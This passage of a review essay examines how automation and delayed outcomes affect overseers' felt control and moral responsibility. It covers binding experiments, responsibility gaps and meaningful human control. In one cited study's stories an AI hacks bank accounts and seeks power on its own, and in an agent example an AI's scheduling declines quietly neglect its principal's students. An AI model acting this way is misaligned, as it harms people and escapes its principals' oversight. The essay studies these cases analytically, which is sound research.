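The flight-simulator experiment in which binding persisted at 2,250 milliseconds more closely resembles the two drone landings. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the participant or the system had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel, and press a button to engage it. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed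 whether this had resolved the conflict.

In some blocks of trials, participants did all three jobs. In others, they entered and engaged a heading the system had chosen, only pressed the button, or only watched. With each increase in automation, they judged the wait for the message to be longer and rated themselves as having caused the manoeuvre less strongly. Participants pressed the same button and the actual wait was the same whether or not they had chosen the heading, so the difference in felt control must come from what they did before the press.

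The experiment by Berberian and colleagues is the best evidence that a machine's role by itself affects felt control, although it was small. Each participant completed nine trials at each level of automation, three for each delay. Berberian and colleagues report that the time estimates and the ratings were strongly correlated within each person, at −0.84 on average, and take this as support for using binding to measure agency. But each correlation is based on only four points, one for each level of automation, so any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate about as strongly.

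Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested a simpler division of work on 180 people. One group produced a tone by pressing a key whenever they liked, another pressed the key after an alert from the computer, and for the third the computer produced the tone by itself. The tone came after a delay of 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds, and participants reproduced that delay. On average, their reproductions were 29 milliseconds too short when they chose when to press, 31 too long when the computer alerted them, and 84 too long when they only watched.

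People who wait for an alert and then press a key resemble an overseer who clicks "approve" whenever a request appears. The alert removed only their choice of when to act, but this accounted for about half of the difference between acting freely and watching. Distraction increased the average error in this group alone, from 2 milliseconds too long when people had to remember two letters to 61 when they had to remember eight. An overseer who approves requests while doing other work might therefore feel even less involved, though differences of this size are small compared with the variation in individual estimates, which had a standard deviation of about 400 milliseconds.

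Zanatto and colleagues recommend that a system alert people about two seconds before they need to act. Their data do not support this, because they varied the delay between the key press and the tone, not between the alert and the key press.

### A partner that can step in

Many overseers share a task with a system that can also act by itself. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) imitated this with a circle that grew on a screen. Participants lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red first. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with an artificial partner called "Bobby", a simple program that could also stop the circle and stepped in on 30 per cent of trials. When a participant stopped the circle, a tone sounded at once and the circle changed colour 600 to 1,000 milliseconds later.

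Le and colleagues analysed only the trials on which participants had acted, so the action, the delay and the effect were the same with Bobby as without. In the first experiment, with 123 people in the analysis, the average rating of control on a scale from 1 to 100 was 68.7 alone and 63.5 with Bobby. However, binding was stronger with Bobby, which most researchers would take as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency. People reproduced the delay at 91 per cent of its true length with Bobby and at 98 per cent when alone.

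A second experiment, with 102 people in the analysis and slightly longer delays, repeated both results. Control ratings were 71.6 alone and 62.0 with Bobby, and reproductions were 89 and 84 per cent of the true length. On added trials where Bobby watched but could not act, control ratings were 69.7, which was reliably higher than when Bobby could act and not measurably different from working alone. The drop in ratings therefore came from Bobby's ability to act rather than its presence.

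It is less clear that binding rose for the same reason. When Bobby only watched, reproductions were 87 per cent of the true length, not reliably different from either of the other conditions. The evidence for any increase in binding is fairly weak in both experiments. Le and colleagues propose that binding rose because people with a partner could have left the job to Bobby, which made stopping the circle more of a choice. This would fit other evidence that having more options strengthens binding.

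Participants acted on about 82 per cent of trials when alone and about 67 per cent when with Bobby. This drop isn't good evidence of complacency, because Bobby sometimes acted before they did.

People may need to see a machine as an agent before it reduces their sense of control. Le and colleagues cite an experiment by Ciardo and colleagues (2020) in which people felt less control over stopping a balloon from bursting when a robot could also stop it, but not when their partner was a mechanical pump. But when Le and colleagues asked their own participants how readily they attribute human qualities to machines, the answers had no relation to either measure of agency in the first experiment.

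Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, tested 46 students with motorised handles that moved a cursor to one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed each press after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds. Students worked alone, with another student, or with a computer that chose the button and pulled their hand towards it. On a scale from −3 to +3, their average rating of agency was 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer, but their average time estimates did not differ reliably among the three conditions.

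Those averages combine opposite results at short and long delays. When the delay was 300 milliseconds, students gave longer estimates with the computer than alone (341 milliseconds against 314). When it was 700 milliseconds, they gave shorter ones (632 against 682). On the usual interpretation, sharing control with the computer weakened their feeling of agency at the short delay and strengthened it at the long one. More likely, they were less sure of the timing with the computer and guessed closer to the middle of the range.

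These experiments show no constant relation between feeling and judgement when a machine takes part. Both fell with automation in the flight simulator, they went in opposite directions with Bobby, and only the ratings fell with the computer-driven handle. Didion and colleagues mention a similar split in a 2011 experiment by Obhi and Hall, in which people pressed a key together with either a person or a computer. Participants showed binding with a person but not with a computer. With the computer, they still judged that they had caused the tone if told they had.

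Researchers also dispute whether binding measures agency at all, so the ratings deserve more weight. In every experiment described so far that collected ratings, they varied as expected with how the work was divided between person and machine. But participants in all of those experiments could tell what the machine was doing.

### Help that nobody notices

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) tested what happens when people cannot tell whether a computer is carrying out all their commands. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. The computer carried out every command on half of the trials. On the other half, it discarded any command that would have turned the dot away from the square when the dot was already heading roughly towards it.

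Longer delays made the students slower and lowered their ratings of control. Hidden help made them faster and raised their ratings, but only at 400 and 700 milliseconds. These effects occurred even though the computer discarded 31.5 per cent of their key presses at the shortest delay, 43.5 per cent at the middle one and 50.4 per cent at the longest. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect when the dot was moving straight towards the square.

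Wen and colleagues concluded that people infer control from success, so when the dot reached the square quickly, participants took it as a sign that they were steering well. They also describe an experiment by Metcalfe and Greene in which people played a simple catching game, sometimes with a lenient rule that counted near misses as hits. Participants felt more in control when they scored better, even when they knew that much of the improvement was not their own doing.

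Success can explain only part of how much control the students felt. With hidden help, they did at least as well at a delay of 400 milliseconds as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but they still felt less in control. Delay evidently lowered felt control both directly and by making the task harder. Wen and colleagues estimated the size of each effect with a path model, a set of linked regressions. On a standardised scale, delay had a direct effect of −0.25 and an effect through performance of −0.11. The hidden help had a direct effect of 0.00 and an effect through performance of 0.13.

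Felt control was more closely related to success than to influence over individual movements when the computer secretly removed mistakes, but delay mattered more than either. The figures are only a rough guide. Wen and colleagues say the model fits the data very well, but its fit statistics are perfect, which normally means it has as many free paths as relationships to explain and would fit any data.

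It is also debatable whether the students had less influence. They lost control over many of the dot's turns but gained control over whether it reached the square, which was what they cared about. This is a worthwhile trade-off for most everyday tools, such as a camera that corrects for a shaky hand.

An overseer would be worse off if the drone's software discarded commands that it classified as errors. Landings might go more smoothly and the overseer might feel more in control, but a correct command would have no effect if the software misclassified it. The authority to override a system matters most when the overseer and the system disagree about what counts as a mistake. Pagliari and colleagues note that illusions of control are common in human–machine interaction and may keep operators engaged, and that creating them deliberately raises obvious ethical questions. Such an illusion would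 also hide the loss of actual control from the overseer, the person who most needs to know about it.

### Studies that varied delay and studies that varied only the role

Four of the seven papers compared different delays as well as different roles. The other three varied the delay at random from trial to trial but did not test its effect on felt control.

| Study | Delays compared | Role compared | Rated control | Binding |
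|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfister and colleagues | None | Leading or following another person | No ratings | Stronger in leaders for the follower's response, no difference for its effect |
| Didion and colleagues | None | Choosing the direction or leaving it to the computer | Higher with a choice | No difference |
| Le and colleagues | None | Working alone or with a partner that can act | Lower with the partner | Stronger with the partner |
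| Berberian and colleagues | 750 to 2,250 ms | Four levels of automation | Lower with more automation | Weaker with more automation, at the two longer delays |
| Zanatto and colleagues | 1,250 to 2,250 ms | Acting freely, acting on an alert, or watching | No ratings | Weaker with more automation |
| Wen and colleagues | 100 to 700 ms | All commands carried out or mistakes discarded | Lower with delay, higher with help at the two longer delays | No measurement |
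| Woolford and Suzuki | 300 to 700 ms | Acting alone, with a computer, or with a person | Lowest with the computer | No overall difference |

Only the study by Wen and colleagues shows how delay changed people's ratings, because Berberian and colleagues collected one rating after each block, which mixed different delays, and Woolford and Suzuki collected one rating for each role at the end of the session.

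In the flight simulator, automation affected time estimates at delays of 1,500 and 2,250 milliseconds but not at 750. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, hidden help affected the students' ratings at 400 and 700 milliseconds but not at 100. These results fit the idea that people rely on the immediate match between action and effect while it is informative, and as the delay grows, turn to other evidence, such as how well things went and what they know about the machine. Wen and colleagues favour a similar explanation. But the two experiments used different measures. Also, at 100 milliseconds the help made no reliable difference to the students' speed, so they had little extra success to notice. If the pattern is real, it should be far stronger over months, when there is no immediate match to rely on.

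### Lag in remotely operated machines

Signals often take time to reach a remotely operated machine, which adds to the execution delay. The effect of this lag on felt control was still unclear in 2020, when *Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment*, a review of remote operation, listed delayed or interrupted control among the open questions. The experiments with simulated aircraft and moving dots can only partly substitute for studies of this lag. Berberian and colleagues delayed the feedback on whether a command had worked, but the command itself took effect at once.

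*Removal of proprioception by BCI raises a stronger body ownership illusion* (2016) describes an experiment with a remotely operated humanlike robot. Operators closed the robot's hands either by grasping with their own hands, which a motion-capture system tracked, or by imagining the movement, which a brain–computer interface detected. Operators felt more agency with the brain interface, even though its lag was longer. The suggested reason is that operators who moved their own hands felt the movement before they saw the robot copy it, while those who only imagined it had no such mismatch.

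This suggests that a lag reduces felt control more when it conflicts with a movement the operator can feel. A surgeon working through robotic arms would notice a short lag with every motion. Someone who supervises a drone by clicking on a map makes no movement that resembles flying, so the same lag might hardly affect their felt control, even if it left them too little time to prevent a crash.

*The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome* (2016) compares execution delay with outcome delay. Participants tapped a finger while watching a virtual hand copy the tap, and heard a click as the result. The researchers delayed either the hand or the click by up to 600 milliseconds. Participants' sense of agency was more sensitive to changes in the outcome. If the same holds for machines, a late result will weaken people's sense of control more than a late start. That is a large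 assumption, because participants were watching what looked like their own hand.

### Deciding and approving

In nearly all of this research, participants report on movements or their effects. Kong (2026) argues in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* that this research neglects an earlier stage, and proposes adding decision-level agency, the experience of originating a decision and committing to it, even if no movement follows ("I chose this option"). Kong distinguishes this from action-level agency, the experience of controlling one's own body ("I moved my hand"), and outcome-level agency, the experience of causing an effect in the world ("I turned on the light").

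Kong makes the addition mainly because generative AI can influence people while they are still deciding, by making some options prominent and giving reasons for them. A person may then press the button freely and cause the result, even though the choice was hardly theirs. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower ratings of decision-level agency but leave outcome-based measures unchanged.

The paper is conceptual and contains no new data, but Kong cites an experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2021) in which people reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed a thought had triggered it as when they believed a movement had. This supports the idea that people can feel agency without moving. The flight-simulator results are less favourable to the prediction about AI. When the system chose the heading, participants also gave lower ratings of having caused the manoeuvre,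 so the loss of agency was not limited to the decision. Kong could reply that a suggestion leaves more room for choice than an autopilot that picks the heading.

The proposal is useful for thinking about overseers who only approve. An official who receives a list of 200 refusals from the eligibility software and clicks "approve all" has action-level agency over the click, and may correctly judge that it caused 200 refusals. But they would have little decision-level agency if they never considered doing anything else. An official who read the cases and could have rejected any of the refusals would have made the same click with the same effect, but would have much better grounds for thinking "I decided this".

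Decision-level agency also includes choosing not to act, which key-press experiments leave out. An overseer who watches a drone approach a crowded garden, considers stopping it, and lets it continue has made a decision without touching anything. Much of an overseer's work consists of decisions like this, and temporal binding cannot measure them because there is no action for the outcome to bind to.

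The feeling of having made a decision can come before any consequence arrives, so a long delay in the outcome cannot weaken that feeling when it occurs. The feeling could only fade from memory later. After 90 days, the official who read the cases might therefore still feel that the refusals were their own decision, while the one who clicked "approve all" might barely remember the day. This is a guess, since the delays in these experiments lasted a few seconds at most.

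## Responsibility for an outcome that arrives late

An official who barely remembers clicking "approve all" may still have to account for 200 refusals. Psychologists can measure how responsible the official feels, but rating scales can't settle whether the official is morally responsible. Good evidence shows that having a choice affects how responsible an overseer feels, but there is very little evidence on whether delay does.

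### What makes an overseer feel responsible

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is the most direct evidence on overseers. People left with only one action, after a simulated AI system greyed out the others as unsafe, felt less responsible for an unavoidable crash on the last of ten flights than people who had a choice. The system never greyed out the right action when there was one. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

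After the crash, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from one to seven. Having a second action to choose from raised their sense of responsibility, but the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ reliably from one another.

The second option did not make the flights safer. Over the first nine flights, people with one action made better decisions than people with two, four or six, who did about equally well. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also point out that a designer could abuse this by leaving a pointless alternative on the screen, so that the overseer has a choice in name only.

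The main result calls for caution for two reasons. The groups with a choice had made more mistakes in the first nine flights, so they had more reason to suspect that the last crash was their fault too. Also, Faas and colleagues treat the answer as a rating of moral responsibility, but a person can agree that they were "responsible for the crash" and mean only that they caused it.

It is also unclear whether overseers without a choice blamed the AI instead. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a reliable difference between people with one available action and people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

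Faas and colleagues varied the number of options, not the delay. All participants filled in the questionnaire after the last flight, within minutes of the crash, so the experiment cannot show how responsible they would have felt if they had heard about the crash a month later.

Setting an AI system a task is similar to giving an order, and clicking "confirm" on its only recommendation is a little like following one. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), participants could choose to deliver shocks, could command someone else to, or had to do as they were told. On average, they rated their responsibility at 89 per cent when they chose freely and pressed the key themselves, 81.5 per cent when they gave the command, and 41 per cent when they received it. The difference between the first two figures was not reliable. Giving a command therefore left felt responsibility more or less intact, which fits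 the finding that people who instruct a computer still judge that they caused the result. The orders in this experiment came from people, however, not from an AI system.

Research on military decisions offers less evidence about felt responsibility than its subject suggests. For *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues built a battlefield simulation in which participants had to decide whether to launch an attack when moral values conflicted. They aimed to test how a system's autonomy affects agency and moral decisions, but their main conclusion is that the simulation is suitable for future research. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, the same group studied the time available before a decision, not the wait for its consequence. In *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, three of the group, Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026),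 list "responsibility shift" among the risks of autonomous systems, alongside skill decay and misplaced trust. That worry is reasonable, but listing it does not show how large the risk is.

AI advice may well influence what people decide. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a hypothetical war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, 30 cadets changed their choice (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds simply because the question came up again. The changes also don't show that cadets felt less responsible,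 since a cadet who follows a robot's advice could feel just as responsible for the result as one who ignores it.

People may sometimes involve an AI because it makes them feel less responsible. In an experiment on sharing money, *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* found that people who involved an AI gave less to the other person. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. This is a correlation, so some of them may have decided to use the AI first and justified it afterwards.

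### Distance in time and moral judgement

There is much more research on how distance in time affects moral judgement in general. In 1991 Jones proposed that ethical decisions in organisations depend on an issue's "moral intensity", which has six characteristics. *An Analysis of the Factor Structure of Jones’ Moral Intensity Construct* (2006) lists them as the magnitude of the consequences, social consensus, probability of effect, temporal immediacy, proximity, and concentration of effect. According to AccountingTools' *Moral intensity definition*, temporal immediacy is the time between the present and the start of the consequences, and the sooner they start, the more intense the issue. If Jones is right, an official can be expected to feel less moral pressure about a software change that will refuse people next year than about one that will refuse them tonight.

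Five experiments in *Moral concerns are greater for temporally distant events* seem to contradict this. People expected to feel guiltier about behaving selfishly in a distant situation than in a near one, and thought they would be more likely to act altruistically. But in these experiments the whole situation was distant, including the selfish act, whereas an overseer acts now and the harm comes later, as in Jones's model. Both findings could therefore be correct. People also find it easy to expect high standards of themselves in a distant situation.

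The experiments on distance drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly. Researchers disagree about how this affects moral judgement. In 2008 Eyal and colleagues reported that people judged distant wrongs more harshly, and argued that distance leads people to give more weight to principles and less to mitigating details. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, induced abstract thinking directly and found that it made judgements less harsh. They asked 34 students to write down either why or how they would stay healthy, and then to judge four wrongs, such as cheating in an exam. On a scale where 5 was the harshest judgement, the "why" group averaged 2.5 and the "how" group 3.7. Three more experiments gave similar results, and so did a repeat of one of Eyal's own. Gong and Medin then worked with Eyal but could not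 find out why their results differed.

How long ago an act happened may also change what people consider when they judge it. *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent* describes a study in which participants read about a killing. When the killing had happened 75 years ago instead of two weeks ago, they gave more weight to whether the killer had the goal in mind when he acted, and less to whether he was in control of the physical act. Perhaps people who review a wrongful refusal years later will likewise care more about what the official was trying to achieve than about the click. But a killing causes immediate harm however long ago it took place, so the study is not evidence about delayed outcomes.

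Delay may lower felt responsibility by lowering felt control. *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* (Spaccasassi, Cenka and colleagues, 2023) provides some indirect support. Among the 70 people tested, ratings of agency over a sound fell steadily as its delay rose from 100 to 900 milliseconds. People with a stronger sense of agency also judged others more strictly for causing harm by accident. The correlations were modest, at around 0.3. They compare different people, not the same person at different delays, and they concern judgments of other people's actions.

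The agency question was also odd. Participants could answer that their click had caused the sound without any delay, that it had caused the sound with some delay, or that the computer had caused it. Someone who noticed a 900-millisecond delay and was certain they had caused the sound would have to choose the second answer, which counted as weaker agency. Part of the fall in ratings may therefore show only that people can tell a longer delay from a shorter one.

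No published experiment appears to have varied how late an outcome arrives and measured how responsible an overseer felt. The closest is probably the game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), where outcomes came late and players often blamed the wrong AI agent. *Delay of Consequences and the Riskiness of Decisions* (Jones and Johnson, 1973) also concerns delayed outcomes, but its hypothesis is about risk-taking, which it predicts will increase when the consequence of a decision is further away.

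A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could repeat the drone experiment with three groups who learn of the crash after a minute, a day or a month, and ask each group the same question as soon as it finds out. They would also need to separate the two parts of the feedback delay, because a crash that happens today but that the overseer hears about in a month might feel quite different from damage that takes a month to occur. Without the data I can only guess, but choice strongly affected felt responsibility in the drone experiment, and a delay does not take away a choice already made. Felt responsibility might therefore last longer than the feeling of control, at least for people who remember deciding.

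### Power and knowledge when the harm comes late

Whether an overseer is responsible for an outcome does not depend on whether they feel responsible. Two of the conditions for moral responsibility introduced earlier matter most here. Faas and colleagues call them the causal condition, which requires that the person's actions contributed to the outcome, and the epistemic condition, which requires that the person understood why the harm might occur and how to prevent it. A delay can make both conditions harder to meet.

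A software change that leads to an applicant being refused cover six months later has caused the refusal just as much as one that leads to a refusal overnight. But a longer delay leaves more time for other things to contribute. During those six months, the contractor may have updated the software again and a caseworker may have entered the wrong income. The official who approved the original change might then be one of several people who contributed to the refusal, or might not have contributed at all, and it becomes harder to establish which.

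A delay can also increase responsibility, because it gives people more chances to prevent the harm. *Reversal of Fortune* (Frenga, Schweitzera and McCrea, 2015) reports three studies, with a total of 338 participants, on how people judge negligence. Earlier research had found that people blame a negligent person less when more steps separate the negligence from the harm. Frenga and colleagues found this effect surprisingly hard to reproduce, but could easily get participants to assign more blame when there were more steps. Participants could see each extra step as another missed opportunity to prevent the harm. The studies varied the number of steps, not the amount of time, but the same reasoning applies to time if the person could have used it to prevent the harm.

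An overseer's ability to use the time, and so her responsibility, depends on which part of the feedback delay is long. Suppose an official learns on Monday that a faulty change will cut off 500 people on Friday. The outcome delay gives her four days to stop it, and she has little excuse if she does nothing. Now suppose the feedback delay is about the same, but the change cuts them off on Monday and she hears about it on Friday. Because of the reporting delay, she can shorten the harm but can't prevent it.

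The epistemic condition depends on what the overseer knew, or should have known, at the time of each decision. Suppose the official approves a change on 1 September, wrongful refusals begin that night, appeals reach her on 1 December, and the contractor repairs the software on 1 March. People who review the case in March know about every refusal, but it would be unfair to judge her September decision as if she had known about them too. Reviewers should consider whether there were warnings in September, such as failed test cases, and whether she ignored them.

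From 1 December she knows what she did not know before. If she can suspend the refusals but lets them continue until March, she is responsible for three months of them, even if her original approval was blameless. If only the contractor can stop them, she is responsible for how hard she presses for a repair. A late outcome therefore requires at least two judgments about the same person, one of her original decision and one of what she did after learning its effects, and acting well in one case may not excuse a failure in the other.

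Her ignorance between September and December does not automatically excuse her either. She knew that appeals take about 90 days to come in. If she arranged no earlier check, such as calling a sample of refused applicants in the first week, she accepted three months of not knowing. An overseer often cannot predict a particular fault but can predict how long it would take to hear about one, and ignorance is a weaker excuse when that delay is more predictable.

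### Nobody responsible, or the wrong person

A responsibility gap is what philosophers call a case where an autonomous system causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, gives the example of an accident with a fully autonomous car, where it is hard to say whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the person in the driver's seat should be held responsible. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen what the car would do or stopped it in time.

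A long delay can make it look as if nobody was responsible for an outcome when somebody was. If the official who approved a change has moved to another department and the contractor has replaced its team, it may be difficult to find anybody who had both the power and the knowledge to be held responsible, even if such a person existed. Losing track of that person is a failure of record-keeping. In a true responsibility gap, no such person existed, so nobody could be identified even from perfect records.

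The opposite mistake is to blame a person who had little control. Elish calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers, and a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and the company behind it. Faas and colleagues also worry that overseers whose options an AI has restricted could become scapegoats. An official whose name is on the approval log is easy to blame a year later, especially if the log does not record that she had ten minutes to review 200 cases.

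In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people divide the blame between a user and an AI. About 160 participants each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In the first, the user orders the hacking; in the second, the user asks the AI only to make money; in the third, the user asks for neither. Participants rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, from 0 to 100.

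| What the user asked for | What the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | Nothing | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Money | To hack bank accounts | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither | To seek power, and to hack bank accounts for money | 49.4 | 73.2 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user far more than the AI, although the AI acted last and was closer to the harm. Being further from the outcome evidently does not protect someone who chose both the goal and the means. This distance is along a chain of events, though, and the stories did not compare an immediate theft with one that happened months later.

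The last row is more worrying for overseers. The user had asked for neither the money nor the hacking, yet participants gave them nearly half the maximum blame, as much as they gave a user who had asked for money. This looks like a crumple zone, though one could argue that anyone who starts such a system deserves some blame.

In further experiments, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, and participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI even when both did the same thing. When the story mentioned the developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one. An inquiry that examines only the user may therefore judge that person more harshly than one that also examines the developer. Wording may matter too. Lo Bue and colleagues summarise an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which people assigned responsibility differently depending on whether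 they read "Dr. AI advised" or "the AI system was used to advise", particularly if they had less experience of such systems.

The pilot of the Orlando drone show discussed earlier spoke openly about his part in the crash, while neither Deloitte nor the state of Michigan has acknowledged a systemic fault behind the refusal of Marie Noon's application. Timing may have contributed to this difference, since the harm in Orlando was sudden and visible while the harm in Michigan was slow and private. But a drone crash also brings in accident investigators to establish the cause, and a refused application does not. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that people are less likely to accept responsibility for late harm.

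### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a theory of what people must be able to do with an autonomous system to remain responsible for its actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed the best-known version in 2018, with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the reasons of the relevant people, so that if their reasons were different, it would behave differently. A self-driving car that takes a slower road because its passenger cares more about safety than speed is tracking that reason, even if the passenger is asleep.

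Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. Tiebosch imagines a man called Mark who asks a medical AI for a diagnosis. The system does what he wants, so it satisfies tracking. But if Mark has no medical training and no idea how the system works, he is not suited to take responsibility for a wrong diagnosis, and tracing fails unless somebody else is.

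People have many reasons at once, and these reasons can conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore arrange them by distance from the action. A proximal reason is immediate and specific, such as wanting to lock the door. A distal reason is broader and more remote in time, such as not wanting burglars in the house. As an illustration, they suggest that a system should act on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. A system that follows this rule will sometimes disobey a direct command, but on this theory its user can still be in control.

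Tiebosch argues that research on the sense of agency supports the theory, because people can feel in control when a system overrides their commands to serve their wider goal. One example is Wen and colleagues' moving-dot experiment, in which a computer discarded students' steering mistakes. The experiment fits the tracking condition well because the computer served the students' goal, but it supports the tracing condition much less because hardly any of them realised what the computer was doing. A person can therefore feel in control and get what they want even when one of the two conditions for meaningful control is missing.

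Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition limits how long an outcome may take, which makes the theory more useful for slow systems than one based on stop buttons. Eligibility software can track the purpose of a benefits programme for years without anyone intervening. But delay makes it harder to know whether the conditions hold. If the software starts refusing eligible people, it stops tracking that purpose immediately, but the office may not find out for three months. Tracing can also lapse without anyone noticing, when the last person who understood the software retires.

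### Answering for harm without being at fault

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply these ideas to AI agents, which pursue a goal through many actions of their own. An overseer cannot approve every action without losing the benefit of having an agent. Baum and colleagues argue that a person must therefore also oversee the agent beforehand, by giving it what they call a normative agenda. The agenda sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values to weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must ask a human. The person who sets the agenda, whom they call the principal, then reviews what the agent has done and revises the agenda.

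Their main example is the Secretary Agent. The head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the time. Over a working week, most of the people the agent turns away are students. She is committed to mentoring them and would object if she saw the pattern, but she couldn't see it in any single decision.

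The agent responds well to her proximal reasons (avoid a double booking) and badly to a distal one (look after the students). In Baum and colleagues' example, the problem builds up over one week. Suppose instead that it continues for six weeks, with the agent declining five requests a week, until a student complains to the department that he has had no supervision since the term began. By then the agent has declined 30 requests, and the student has spent six weeks on an analysis that a single meeting would have stopped.

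The principal did not decline the requests, know about them, or foresee the pattern. Baum and colleagues still think she must answer for the neglect of her students, whether or not she was at fault, and they call this strict moral answerability. Her role as a supervisor obliged her to guard against such neglect before anything went wrong. When she handed her diary to an agent, this meant setting a suitable agenda and checking how it worked. They reject a test that requires control and foresight of each action, under which nobody would be responsible, because a person who delegates to an agent gives up that kind of control.

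Someone who is answerable in this sense owes an explanation but does not necessarily deserve blame. The student can demand her reasons. She can justify what happened by showing that the other meetings mattered more, or excuse it by admitting that the agenda was inadequate but showing that she could not reasonably have known. She can also argue that the harm was outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these replies is true, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

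The six-week delay affects how good her answer can be, but not whether she has to give one. After one week, she could plausibly say that nobody would have spotted a pattern in five declined meetings. After six weeks, the strength of that excuse depends on what she did in the meantime. If she had planned to review the agent's decisions every Friday, she had five chances to notice before the final week. The table applies Baum and colleagues' categories to some versions of the story.

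| What went wrong | Who must answer | Prospects for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda was reasonable, she held every review, and the harm still occurred | The principal | She can explain herself without deserving blame |
| She left mentoring out of the agenda, although her role plainly required it | The principal | Open to blame unless she has an excuse |
| She skipped the Friday reviews | The principal | Open to blame, and more so with each review missed |
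| The agenda put students first, but the agent did not follow it | The provider of the agent, and possibly the principal as well | The provider has to explain the failure |

When the principal and the provider are both answerable, each owes a full explanation. Baum and colleagues argue that more responsibility for one person does not mean less for another. This view is useful when a fault comes to light late, because each party has usually had time to find evidence against the other. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who should pay compensation.

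The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to answerability without fault because he thinks people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it. If the principal could not have foreseen the harm, she had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from Kiener's earlier work that a person with no opportunity at the moment of harm may still have had one beforehand, when she could take precautions against harm of that type. The principal had that opportunity when she wrote the agenda and every time she revised it. Because this opportunity comes before the harm, it makes no difference whether the harm follows in a minute or a year.

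The reply works, but it offers less than people who worry about responsibility gaps usually want, which is to know whom they may blame or who will put things right. Strict answerability guarantees only that somebody owes them an explanation. That is still worth having, since the student in the example presumably wants one, and Baum and colleagues say he has a right to it even if the person who owes it can no longer reconstruct how the agent weighed his requests. But after a long delay, she may only be able to say honestly that she doesn't know why the agent did what it did.

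The claim that the principal's obligation requires only setting and maintaining the agenda raises a further difficulty. She could also have asked her students how their work was going, which would probably have exposed the problem in the first week. Baum and colleagues could reply that this counts as inspection, since they want inspection to include the views of people the agent affects. But if every sensible precaution counts as part of the agenda or its inspection, the claim becomes true by definition and gives the principal little guidance.

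The account also covers only a single human principal. Baum and colleagues say it would need further work before it could apply to an institution or to several people who share oversight. It therefore does not cover the benefits office, where officials, managers and a contractor all have a part in each refusal and the delays are longest.

### Moral luck and the appearance of control

Moral luck is the problem that people's responsibility seems to depend on things they cannot control. Two research heads might write the same agenda with the same care. One head's students book early, so her agent rarely turns them away, while the other's students ask at the last minute. Only the second head faces a complaint, which seems unfair.

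Baum and colleagues accept that their account shifts luck without removing it. It now matters whether the agenda happened to cover the cases that arose, rather than whether the agent happened to behave well on a particular day. They reply that both research heads are answerable for what their agents do within their roles, however things turn out. Luck affects only whether a principal ends up with a justification, an excuse or neither, and an excuse is meant for someone who could not have anticipated the problem. They add that having a role always involves some exposure to luck.

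This is a fair reply about answerability, but it does not fully deal with the luck that delay introduces. If one principal's student complains after a week and another's waits six weeks, the second principal's agent does far more damage under the same agenda. She can point out that she did not control when the student complained. But if she relied on complaints to reveal faults, she chose to leave their duration to luck, when regular reviews would have limited it.

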